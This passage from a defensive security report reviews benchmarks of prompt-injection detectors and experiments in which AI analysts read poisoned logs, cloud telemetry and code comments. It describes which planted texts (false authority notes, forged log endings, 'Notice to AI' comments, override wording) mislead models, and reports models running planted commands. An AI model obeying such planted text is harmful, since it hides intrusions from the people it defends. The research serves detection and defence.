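| Prompt Guard 1 | 22.5% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 59.5% | 0% |

The second version of ProtectAI's detector caught the most injections, but only because it flagged almost everything. Its likelihood ratio was about 0.9, so a flag was slight evidence against an injection. Prompt Guard 2's ratio was about 1.2, which makes its flags nearly useless, and DataSentinel's was about 6.

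Llama Guard 4 (a general safety model from Meta) did better when given the attack text alone, but DataSentinel did worse, catching just one text in 79. Syros and colleagues call such drops surprising and do not explain them. One possible explanation is that the attacks were written for an agent in the middle of a task, so they did not work on a detection model whose only task was to repeat a key. If so, a known-answer test may miss an injection that depends on the analyst model's own context.

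All 817 injected observations came from combining 31 page contents with those 79 texts, so they represent far fewer than 817 separate attacks. The 109 clean pages are too few to measure a low false-positive rate. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 3%, which is thousands of times too high for a SOC that handles a million events a day, ten of them injections.

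### Injections that wait

Szczepaniak and colleagues studied injections that tell a model to act later, once a condition is met, such as the user ending the conversation, and compared each with an immediate command that had the same goal. Across seven models, the delayed versions led to the harmful action in 16.5% of cases and the immediate ones in 2.4%. An analyst model that reads a log entry early in a long investigation could be vulnerable in the same way. The injection is best detected when the record first arrives, because by the time the model acts, the text is already part of the conversation.

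Testing detectors fairly on these attacks was difficult. In an early version of the team's data, each attack was a single sentence of about 20 words, while the harmless documents had a median of about 120 words. A classifier could reach near-perfect accuracy by learning that short texts were attacks. The team removed this shortcut by placing each attack in the middle of a harmless document. A SOC that builds its own test set could easily make the same mistake, for example by comparing isolated injections with whole log files.

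Using the corrected data, the team scored Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and PIShield on the same 8,002 documents, half of which contained an injection. The first two columns below show these results at the default threshold. The other two show results at a false-positive rate of at most about 1% from two further tests, one on documents with delayed injections and one on the output of an agent's tools.

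| Detector | Recall, default threshold | False-positive rate, default threshold | Recall on documents, strict threshold | Recall on tool output, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 13.6% | 0.08% | 52.7% | 17.6% |
| PIGuard | 35.6% | 1.35% | 40.5% | 1.2% |
| PIShield | 77.9% | 48.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

Prompt Guard 2 looks poor at its default threshold because that threshold is very cautious about flagging text. Its likelihood ratio at that setting is about 170, better than the 45 of the hypothetical detector in the earlier examples, although this estimate rests on only three false flags. PIShield has far higher recall but a likelihood ratio of only 1.6.

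The delayed phrasing does not obviously help injections evade detectors. PIGuard caught 47% of the delayed injections and 24% of the immediate ones, and PIShield caught both equally often, although the paper presents delayed injections as a way past existing defences. Their danger seems to come mainly from their effect on the model that reads them.

The last two columns matter most for security data. The documents were mostly prose and chat, while the tool output was JSON, a format of labelled fields that many logs also use. PIShield went from worst on the documents to best on the tool output, where PIGuard caught almost nothing, so a SOC that chose a detector from the document test would have picked the wrong one for this kind of data. When the team used the flags to block attacks, PIShield cut the success rate of delayed injections from 34% to 10%, while PIGuard cut it only to 32%.

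Retraining on the new attacks raised recall on documents to between 88% and 99% at a false-positive rate of 1%. But at the default threshold, the final versions of the two retrained encoders flagged 39% and 47% of harmless Wikipedia articles, up from none before retraining. This was hard to see in the overall scores because Wikipedia was one of eight sources of harmless text. Retrained PIShield flagged 0.3% of the Wikipedia articles. The gains may also be smaller in practice, since the same generator produced the attacks for training and testing.

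### Email attacks from a public contest

Generated attacks may be less varied than those people write. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collects attempts from a public challenge in which contestants emailed an AI assistant protected by several defences. A contestant won by making the assistant send a message with the right content to the right address.

Few attempts fully succeeded. Hashmi and colleagues counted 370,724 attempts in the first phase, of which 0.814% fully succeeded, and 90,916 in the second, of which 0.337% did. About half of all attempts got past the defences, but most of those never made the assistant send anything. Every item in the collection is an attempted attack, so these percentages are not base rates for real email. They do show that accuracy can be misleading, because a program that always predicted failure would be right in more than 99% of cases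 but find none of the roughly 3,300 successes.

Hashmi and colleagues used the two phases to test whether a word-frequency classifier can detect new attacks. They first split the attempts randomly into training and test sets, then trained on the first phase and tested on the second. They measured performance with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| What the classifier had to predict | F1, random split | F1, first phase to second |
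|---|---|---|
| The attempt gets past the defences | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| The assistant uses a tool | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| The attempt fully succeeds | 0.17 | 0.00 |

A random split puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by memorizing. The test across phases is closer to what a SOC faces, where the detector always predates the attack. But this test is harder than plain detection, because the classifier had to predict how far an attempt would get, not just whether the email contained an injection.

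Hashmi and colleagues also compared how well detectors could tell whether a text was an attack at all. They set strict thresholds using NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with attack-like words. At those thresholds, five pretrained encoders, including both of ProtectAI's, caught none of the 1,272 attacks that NVIDIA had generated for agents. The team's own system, which also checks for conflicts between the user's request and the email, caught 2% at a strict threshold. At a looser one it caught all of them but flagged 28% of the harmless prompts. The gpt-4.1-mini judge caught about 75% and flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts, by far the best result on this set. The team's system scored higher than the judge on another collection of indirect injections.

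### Attackers who adapt

In most of these tests, the attacker does not adapt to the detector. Shire and Kim acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark. A determined intruder may study the detector first, and detectors perform much worse against intruders who do.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past every detector the paper evaluated, even when several guardrails worked together. It still recommends detectors as a useful but limited layer, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. *WARD* (2026) found that existing guard models lost much of their recall when attacks targeted the guard itself, and that attackers succeeded more often when they had more tries. Munirathinam reports that one of his detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 when the attacker knew how it worked. In another small test, all 20 attacks evaded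 one of his detectors, but his full set of detectors caught them all.

Developers often report better results for their own designs. *WARD* presents a new detector that kept nearly perfect recall under the attacks that defeated the others. *PIShield* (2025) reports a consistently low miss rate in an adaptive test and offers the plausible explanation that changes that made an injection more effective against the model also made it easier to detect. But DataSentinel's developers had also reported almost no misses against adaptive attacks, and it then caught only one in 79 of the MUZZLE texts, which nobody had designed to evade it. Until outsiders have attacked a detector, its developers' figures are probably best read as an upper limit on its performance.

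An attacker who plants text in a company's logs seldom learns whether a detector flagged it, so he cannot improve it by trial and error on the live system. He can still practise on a copy, because ProtectAI's detectors, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 are all free to download. A SOC can make this practice less reliable by training a detector on its own telemetry, but it must then retrain the detector regularly. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lists the need for retraining as one of the main weaknesses of detectors in general.

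Lower recall against skilled attackers also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, which assumed 90% recall, an intruder with a stolen password had reason to leave out AI-directed text once the SOC investigated about 6% of its flags. If he reduces the detector's recall on his own text to 10%, the SOC would have to investigate half of its flags to deter him. If he gets recall below 5%, even investigating every flag would not be enough.

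## False alarms on harmless security text

Security teams write and collect a lot of harmless text that resembles an attack. Examples include manuals on prompt injection, threat reports that quote it, and detection rules that contain the phrases they match. In Record C, an employee reports a suspicious sentence by copying it into a ticket. A detector's tendency to flag such harmless text, called over-defense, is therefore a particular problem for a SOC.

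The invented detector scored Record C almost as high as the real attack in Record B. A detector trained on attacks and everyday prompts will tend to do the same, because nearly every training text that contained a sentence like the one in Record C was an attack.

### Suspicious words in harmless sentences

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, traced one false alarm to the word "ignore". The second version of ProtectAI's detector reported an injection when someone asked whether they could ignore a warning in their code, because the model had given that word an extremely high weight.

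They built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences, to measure this problem. They compared word frequencies in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and kept the words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. The table gives some of the results, with recall measured on separate collections of attacks.

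| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms, but it missed most of the attacks. NotInject measures only false alarms, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score.

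Li and Liu gave an early version of their detector, InjecGuard, every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so each one that the detector flagged exposed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences from those tokens, and the team retrained the detector from scratch. This cut the share of NotInject sentences it flagged from 36% to 13% without reducing recall. The result probably holds for PIGuard as well, since *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports identical scores from the two detectors on every text.

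In an earlier step of the same project, Li and Liu added 435 artificial injections in 17 formats, including log files, configuration files and JSON. This raised recall from 70% to 76%, but it also raised the share of harmless NotInject sentences wrongly flagged from 25% to 36%. The additions were all attacks, with no harmless files in the same formats. A SOC that trains a detector on injected log lines should probably add plenty of clean ones too.

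In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two newer general safety models flagged none of the sentences in NotInject. Another, Granite, flagged 1.8% of those with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, put NotInject's suspicious words into harmless requests for six kinds of assistant. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 27% of the requests to a Python assistant but 82% of those to a travel assistant.

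They also trained detectors for three of the six settings. Each detector flagged at most about 2% of harmless requests in its own setting and missed almost no attacks. But on NotInject, the new design flagged 21% of the sentences, even though its harmless training examples used NotInject's suspicious words. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test requests, so the detectors may have learned its style along with the task.

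### Choosing the threshold for false alarms

A detector's default threshold usually treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argued in *PromptShield* that this is wrong where attacks are rare. They proposed choosing a tolerable false-positive rate first, then finding the threshold that produces it and measuring recall at that threshold.

Prompt Guard 1 did badly by this standard. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. Lowering the false-positive rate to about 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at the same false-positive rate on its own data.

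The usual summary score doesn't show this weakness because it covers all thresholds, including many that no SOC could use. It measures how often a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text, which was 87% for Prompt Guard 1 and 77% for InjecGuard. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, InjecGuard caught 20% of attacks and Prompt Guard 1 only 13%.

The team's own detector, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, which they acknowledge was a mistake. The 0.05% rate is also based on very few errors, at most a dozen false alarms in a test of about 24,000 texts. Even that rate is more than 50 times the nine in a million needed in the earlier example for half of all flags to be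 right.

### PIDS-Bench

Jacob and colleagues used chat messages and general instructions as their harmless texts. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench partly to test how detectors handle harmless text about security. It has an ordinary test set and another 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

Of these, 872 came from three public collections of chatbot prompts. A filter selected them by topic, such as security, system prompts or instruction design, whether or not any detector flagged them. The researchers wrote the other 600 for the test, in eight groups that included security education, attack analysis and technical documentation. Two people labelled a sample of 200 prompts and agreed in 199 cases on whether the text was harmless, so labelling errors cannot explain the results below.

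The main score on the ordinary test set is F1, whose formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in the first table of 1,000 records has a precision of 70% and a recall of 90%, which give it an F1 of 0.79. A perfect detector scores 1. F1 depends on the base rate because it includes precision. The best detector scored 0.988 on the ordinary test set, where 53% of the texts were injections. If only one text in a thousand were an injection, its precision would be 7% and its F1 would be about 0.13.

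Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. They trained three themselves (a word-frequency classifier and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa) and used four that others had released.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Public prompts flagged | Written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
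| ProtectAI, version 2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (small) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The trained DeBERTa model flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in the ordinary test but nearly a third of the harmless public prompts about security. Someone choosing a detector by F1 would have picked this model without seeing its high false-alarm rate on security prompts.

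The paper suggests that training specifically on injections causes over-defense, since the two general safety models, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, flagged fewer of the 1,472 prompts overall. The table only partly supports this, because ProtectAI's detector, which is trained on injections, flagged the smallest share of public prompts among the seven models.

A simple list of suspicious phrases also did badly, catching 3.5% of the injections in the ordinary test but flagging 23% of the 1,472 harmless prompts. In a collection of such injections and prompts, a match would be evidence that the text was harmless.

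### Why no threshold solved it

Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-frequency classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT. They trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT five times each from different random starting points, and the lowest rate in any single run was 12.3%.

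In one DeBERTa run, 63% of the 1,472 harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 changes the decision for only about one harmless prompt in twenty. Rescaling the scores to estimate probability better does not help either, because it leaves their order unchanged.

The F1 requirement limits this result, because even with perfect precision, an F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of about 90%. A SOC that would accept 60% recall could use stricter thresholds, which the test excluded. The finding also covers only the three detectors the researchers trained.

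The word-frequency classifier is the only one whose cues could be read directly. Words such as "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden" raised its scores, and words about overriding instructions appeared in 23% of the harmless public prompts. When someone asked for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking, the classifier gave the request an 85% probability of being an injection.

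Sentence structure also affected the false-positive rate. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role or run a script, and 25% of the others. The source of the prompts had a smaller, separate effect. The false-positive rate was 37% for prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 5% for prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers.

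The test differs from a SOC's work because its public prompts are requests to a chatbot, so they address an AI even though they are not injections. A detector that flags a role-play request raises a false alarm about an attack, but it correctly identifies text addressed to a model. The same request would be worth investigating if it appeared in the user-agent field of a web server's logs. The one-third figure therefore may not apply to manuals and threat reports, which are written for human readers.

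### What extra training fixed

A natural remedy is to train the detector on harmless texts that look like attacks, labeled as harmless. Shire and Kim retrained both encoders after adding 419 such examples to the training data, all kept separate from the test data.

| Detector | Written prompts flagged, before and after | Public prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
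| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The extra examples resembled the written prompts in the test. The encoders probably learned to recognize that style of harmless text rather than the general difference between giving an instruction and discussing one. Real users phrase things in ways the written examples did not cover.

False alarms on the public prompts stayed at roughly the same level whether the pool held 100, 200, 300 or 419 examples of the same kind. Nobody has yet tested extra examples drawn from the public collections, so the experiment does not show that this kind of training must fail. A detector that a SOC retrains on invented tickets may pass a test on invented tickets and still raise false alarms on real ones.

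### False alarms caused by format

Text with no suspicious words can still trigger a detector. *Passing the Test You Trained On* replayed the correct tool calls from two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker or language model involved, so every output was harmless. AgentDojo returns data as YAML, a format of labelled fields, and τ-bench returns JSON.

ProtectAI's second version flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 30.1% of the YAML outputs and 66.9% of the JSON outputs. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a short message confirming a password change. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost nothing. A detector that often flagged one kind of output tended to flag the other too, but its results on ordinary prose did not predict its results on either kind.

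PIDS-Bench placed 333 of the harmless security prompts in JSON fields, one per field. DeBERTa flagged 72% of them, compared with 38% of the full set in its original form. Adding a prefix resembling a system instruction raised the share to 92%. Security language and JSON formatting may well compound each other's effect on false alarms in a SOC's logs.

The false-positive rate varied so much with the kind of text tested that a single figure means little. For the second version of ProtectAI's detector, the rate was 0.5% on web pages, 8% on public security prompts, 43% on NotInject and 67% on JSON outputs. In the MUZZLE experiment, it was 98% on clean page contents collected by web agents.

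### From stress tests to daily alerts

A SOC cannot calculate its number of false alarms from any of these figures, because it also needs to know how much of its telemetry resembles the test. If a share q of harmless events is difficult text, with a false-positive rate of f₁, and the rest has a rate of f₂, the overall rate is

f = q·f₁ + (1 − q)·f₂

Suppose that 1,000 of a million daily events are manuals, reports and tickets about security, and that the detector flags 31% of them, as DeBERTa did with the public prompts. The SOC would get 310 false flags a day even if the detector made no mistakes on the other 999,000 events. In the earlier example, nine false flags a day cut precision to 50%, and this detector would produce that many from 29 such documents.

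The value of q is unknown, and so is the value of f₁ for text that a SOC actually collects. None of these papers tests an injection detector on a SOC's production records. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) comes closer than most by studying language models that look for phishing sites. With capable models, its defence against injection did not noticeably increase false alarms on harmless, little-known websites, but weaker models performed less well. These false alarms were sites wrongly labelled as phishing, which is a different error from wrongly flagging text as an injection.

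### A test on real telemetry

A SOC could make the missing measurement by running a detector silently for a month, without blocking anything. The detector would score each text in the form the analyst model receives, including the field name.

Two analysts would then read the flagged texts without seeing the scores. For each one, they would record separately whether it addresses a model, whether it contains an injection or only quotes one, and whether its author seems hostile. If a field produced thousands of flags, a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points.

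Real injections would probably be too rare for the SOC to measure recall from them. The SOC could instead insert known attacks into copies of harmless records, much as *Passing the Test You Trained On* replayed the same tool calls with and without an injection. This would measure recall only for the attacks the SOC thought to insert.

The test would need many harmless records. If a detector flagged none of about 333,000 independent ones, the SOC could be 95% confident that the detector's false-positive rate was below nine in a million. A SOC with a million events a day collects that many records in eight hours. But log lines repeat, and 333,000 near-copies of a few lines would be weak evidence, so the SOC should count distinct texts and spread the sample over the whole month. The month should include a security exercise or the arrival of a large threat report, because false alarms are likely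 to come in bursts at such times.

The SOC should choose its thresholds using the first two weeks and measure the results on the last two. It could then publish the number of false flags per day for each field without releasing the records.

### Thresholds for each field

The results of such a test would let a SOC set a separate threshold for each field, based on how many false flags it is willing to review. Suppose it receives 900,000 user agents and 200 help-desk tickets a day, and will accept five false flags a day from each source. The false-positive rate must then be below six in a million for user agents, but can be 2.5% for tickets. Difficult text may therefore add less review work than its high error rate suggests, if most of it comes from low-volume sources.

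Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of data. Suppose a SOC wants to find the score that only one harmless text in 10,000 exceeds. Even if it collected 30,000 harmless texts from a field, only about three would score above that threshold.

Shire and Kim list setting different detection thresholds by a text's source or structure as an untested idea, and warn that attackers could exploit any structure they control. Field names are safer to use than formatting because a SOC's own software decides which field a text goes into. But an attacker can still choose which field to target, and will prefer the one where the detector has the lowest recall if he can guess which it is. Separate thresholds also can't distinguish a ticket that quotes an injection from one that contains a real injection if the detector gives both the same score.

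Changing the detector's input can also reduce false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, removing the field labels from YAML reduced PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of recall. The detector Sheltron accepts a label for the type of input. Labelling JSON outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes take little effort, but they do not fix a poor detector. With the YAML labels removed, PIGuard still caught only 3% of injections at a false-positive rate of 1%.

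### Training on local records

Kholkar and Ahuja's detectors, trained for particular settings, are the best evidence for local training, although artificial requests are easier to classify than a SOC's records. PIDS-Bench suggests that the training examples should be real tickets and reports rather than imitations.

Jacob and colleagues found that their largest model caught 62% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate when trained on 1,000 texts, and 95% when trained on 20,000. Adding harmless chat messages to the training data greatly reduced false alarms on chat, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught in other data from 71% to 54% at the strictest threshold.

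Record C contains the same sentence as Record B, so a detector trained to treat Record C as harmless may learn to ignore that sentence everywhere. The training text should therefore include the field name and the rest of the ticket, which distinguish a report from an attack. A SOC should also check old records before labeling them harmless, since some may contain attacks that nobody noticed.

### Allowlists

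An allowlist names texts or sources that should not raise an alert. None of these papers measures how well allowlists work for injection detectors, but some uses are clearly safer than others. A SOC can list its own manuals and detection rules by cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. An attacker cannot easily add an injection to such a file without changing its hash, so the edited file would no longer match the list.

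Trusting everything from a known sender is much riskier, because an employee may forward an attacker's email or an intruder may be using the employee's account. An injection written from a stolen account would be the strongest sign of an intrusion, so an allowlist for employees would suppress the most useful flags.

Even a safe allowlist should suppress only the alert. The text still needs to be marked as untrusted or kept away from the analyst model, because the model may follow an instruction quoted in a genuine manual just as it may follow one in an attack.

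### A cheap detector followed by a stronger one

A SOC can run a fast detector on all texts and send only the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate detector. If the second detector's rates are measured on the texts that the first one flagged, the combined false-positive rate is the product of the two false-positive rates, and the combined recall is the product of the two recalls.

The SOC described earlier has a million events and ten injections a day. A first detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would send nine injections and about 10,000 harmless texts to a second detector. In Li and Liu's tests, GPT-4o caught 79% of attacks and flagged 13% of NotInject's sentences. At those rates, using GPT-4o as the second detector would leave about seven true flags and 1,300 false ones. Precision would rise from 0.09% to about 0.5%, and the more expensive GPT-4o would process about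 10,000 texts a day instead of a million.

If a judge with the same recall flagged only 2% of the harmless texts, 200 false flags would remain and precision would be about 3%. But such a low rate may be hard to reach, because a detector is more likely to misclassify text that another detector has misclassified. An injection that the first detector misses also never reaches the second, so the first should have a low threshold for flagging text. Prompt Guard 2 raised few false alarms but had low recall in several tests, so it may be a poor choice for the first detector.

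The later check can also look at what the analyst model did with the text. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) found that a filter flagged 8.2% of harmless passages, mostly text that read like instructions, such as documentation of system commands. Adding stricter prompts and a check of the model's response lowered the rate to 5.7%. Checking the response suits a SOC that wants to protect its model, but is less suited to finding intruders. If the model didn't follow an injection, its response would look normal, and the SOC might dismiss a real attempt as a false alarm.

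A language model used as the second detector could read the whole ticket and judge whether its author is giving an instruction or reporting one, but more context does not guarantee better results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* gave two such judges the user's request along with each tool output. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they caught 54% to 78% of injections, while the best dedicated detector caught 82% in one collection and all of them in the other. Sheltron's false-positive rate on harmless JSON outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7% when it also received the user's request, a use that its documentation does not cover.

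## Experiments with models that read poisoned logs and code

An injection that gets past a detector misleads the analyst model only if the model acts on it. Detector benchmarks count every missed injection equally, but in experiments with models that read logs and code, some kinds of injection nearly always fail and others usually succeed.

### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated artificial logs that followed the format and attack types of two public research collections. Each test used 200 records, 80 of them harmless and 120 containing an attack such as a SQL injection or a network scan. The researchers added the planted text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious record:

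- A direct override orders the model to disregard its instructions and call the record benign.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from someone in the SOC who has already approved the record.
- Forged structure imitates the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict.
- A disguised command is plain text with a label that makes it look like encoded data.

The model had to label the records, summarize them or recommend a response. An injection succeeded if the model labelled a malicious record benign, omitted or played down the attack in a summary, or advised taking no action.

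The researchers compared an undefended model with three defences. The first labelled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a scrubber that replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder. The third kept the labels but not the scrubber, and limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Planted text | Task | Undefended | Labelled fields | Labels and scrubbing | Labels and fixed answers |
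|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | Label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Summary | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| | Response | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| False authority | Label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| | Summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| | Response | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure | Label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| | Summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| | Response | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

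Disguised commands failed in all twelve combinations of task and defence. The experiment did not test malicious records without planted text, so some of the successes in the table could be attacks that the model would have missed anyway. But the model caught every attack that came with a disguised command, so it probably recognizes these attacks well when there is no planted text, unless the disguised text itself made it suspicious.

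Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, because the model has to decide what to leave out. By the paper's count, forged structure never produced an explicit "benign" label in a summary, although the one summary it quotes uses the word. A program that checked summaries for that label would miss nearly all of the 96%.

### What scrubbing changed

The scrubbed records also had labelled fields, so the effect of scrubbing is the difference between the labelled and scrubbed columns. Scrubbing reduced the success rate of attacks that forged structure from 75% to 27% in summaries and from 37% to 8% in recommended responses.

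Scrubbing made false authority attacks less successful in summaries but seemed to make them more successful in labelling and responses. The rise from 15% to 22% in labelling could easily be chance with 120 records. The rises from 11% to 21% in responses and from 5% to 15% for direct overrides in summaries are less easily explained by chance, but a study with 48 results will contain a few such differences by luck. If the effect is real, the scrubber may have removed the crude wording that helped the model recognise the attack and left the persuasive part.

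Pandey and Bhujang call fixed answers the strongest defence because they cut the average attack success rate across all tasks and attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%, compared with 13.2% for scrubbing. But disguised commands, which never worked, count for a quarter of that average. An attacker who knew the results would choose the best attack for each task, and would then succeed against fixed answers 33% of the time in labelling, 38% in summaries and 20% in responses. Against scrubbing, the rates would be 22%, 35% and 21%, which makes scrubbing slightly better against such an attacker.

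Neither ranking reflects false alarms. The 80 harmless records were included to detect any defence that made the model call everything malicious, but the paper reports no results for them.

### The injections a detector most needs to catch

Detectors recognize the wording of direct overrides best, but direct overrides did far less harm in this experiment than false authority or forged structure. Recall counts all these injections equally, regardless of how much harm they did.

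To measure protection, each kind i should count according to how often it succeeds. If there are nᵢ injections of that kind, a share sᵢ of them would mislead the model, and the detector catches a share rᵢ, then the share of successful injections that it prevents is

Σ nᵢsᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢsᵢ

Suppose an undefended model labels 100 records containing direct overrides, none of which work, and 100 containing false claims of authority, which cause all the harm. A detector that catches 92% of the overrides and 40% of the authority claims has a recall of 66% but prevents only 40% of the harm. A detector that misses every override but catches 60% of the authority claims has a recall of only 30% but prevents 60% of the harm. The 92% and 40% come from Munirathinam's results for open overrides and subtler injections, and nobody has measured the detection rate for authority claims in logs.

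Failed override attempts could still help a SOC find intruders, but every record with planted text in this experiment also contained an ordinary attack, which existing signatures might have caught.

The harm each kind of injection does will also change with the model. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple program that imitated an analyst model, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious records on an undefended model, but the measured figure was 0%. Their own results come from one older model and artificial logs, so they may become outdated just as quickly.

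### Newer models and cloud logs

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models, several of them newer, as agents that diagnose faults from cloud logs and can run commands. He planted 32 different commands, most presented as repair instructions, in realistic logs and tested each model five times on each one. He also included ten harmless logs. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran. The table shows results for five of the models under a prompt that told them they could investigate and fix problems.

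| Model | Tried the planted command | Tried any risky command | Tried a risky command on harmless logs | Noticed the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 71.9% |

Noticing an injection did not always stop a model from trying risky commands. Sonnet 4.6 never tried a planted command, but it tried other risky commands in 19.4% of trials with poisoned logs and in none of the 50 trials with harmless ones, so the planted text probably influenced it. Opus 4.6 tried risky commands in 15.6% of trials with poisoned logs but slightly more often with harmless logs, so most of that 15.6% may have nothing to do with injection. These comparisons are rough because they rely on unvalidated patterns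 to identify risky commands.

Telling the models to only report their findings and not run fixes reduced the success rate of planted commands to at most 2% for seven of the eight models. Llama 3.3 still tried the commands in 30% of trials.

Text that looked like part of the job again worked better than open commands. GPT-4o obeyed a command presented as standard procedure in all five trials and an obvious override in none. Detectors also tended to miss disguised commands. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 poisoned logs, and that one contained an obvious override. Google's Model Armor flagged none, and ProtectAI's detector flagged one, along with one of the ten harmless logs. Shah reports that the detectors recognized the same commands when he removed the surrounding log text, which suggests that a SOC should score individual fields as well as whole records.

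Planted telemetry has also misled agents that keep computer systems running. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that attacks by Pasquini and colleagues succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and got past three detectors, including Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that cleaning telemetry according to its structure blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal work. This sounds more promising than a list of suspicious words, because sentences don't belong in a field meant for a number or a machine name. It would presumably help less with emails and tickets, which consist mostly of free text.

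### Comments written for AI reviewers

Source code gives an attacker much more room than a log field does. In March 2026 Cloudflare, an internet company that runs customers' scripts on its network, found that one of these scripts contained thousands of lines of comments in many languages telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an experiment testing whether such comments work. Cisco's security research group, Talos, has run a related test on comments in malware.

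Cloudflare's researchers took 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them phishing sites and a third proxies. They scattered between one and 1,000 "Notice to AI" comments through each script and asked seven unnamed models whether it was malicious, making 18,400 calls in total. The report's main table groups the results by how much of the file the comments made up.

| Share of the file made up of added comments | Scripts detected |
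|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments bias a model towards a benign verdict, while a large number reveal the attack. Both effects may exist, but this table exaggerates them because its groups contain different scripts.

Twenty comments that make up 2% of a 100-kilobyte script make up less than 0.1% of a 3-megabyte one, so the group under 1% must contain a disproportionate number of large scripts. The models usually missed these even without added comments, detecting only 17.6% of scripts over 3 megabytes, partly because some were too long for a model's input and had to be truncated. The groups over 25% must consist mostly of small scripts. The models detected about 96% of scripts under 500 kilobytes without added comments, so the 99% is probably an improvement of a few percentage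 points rather than 32.

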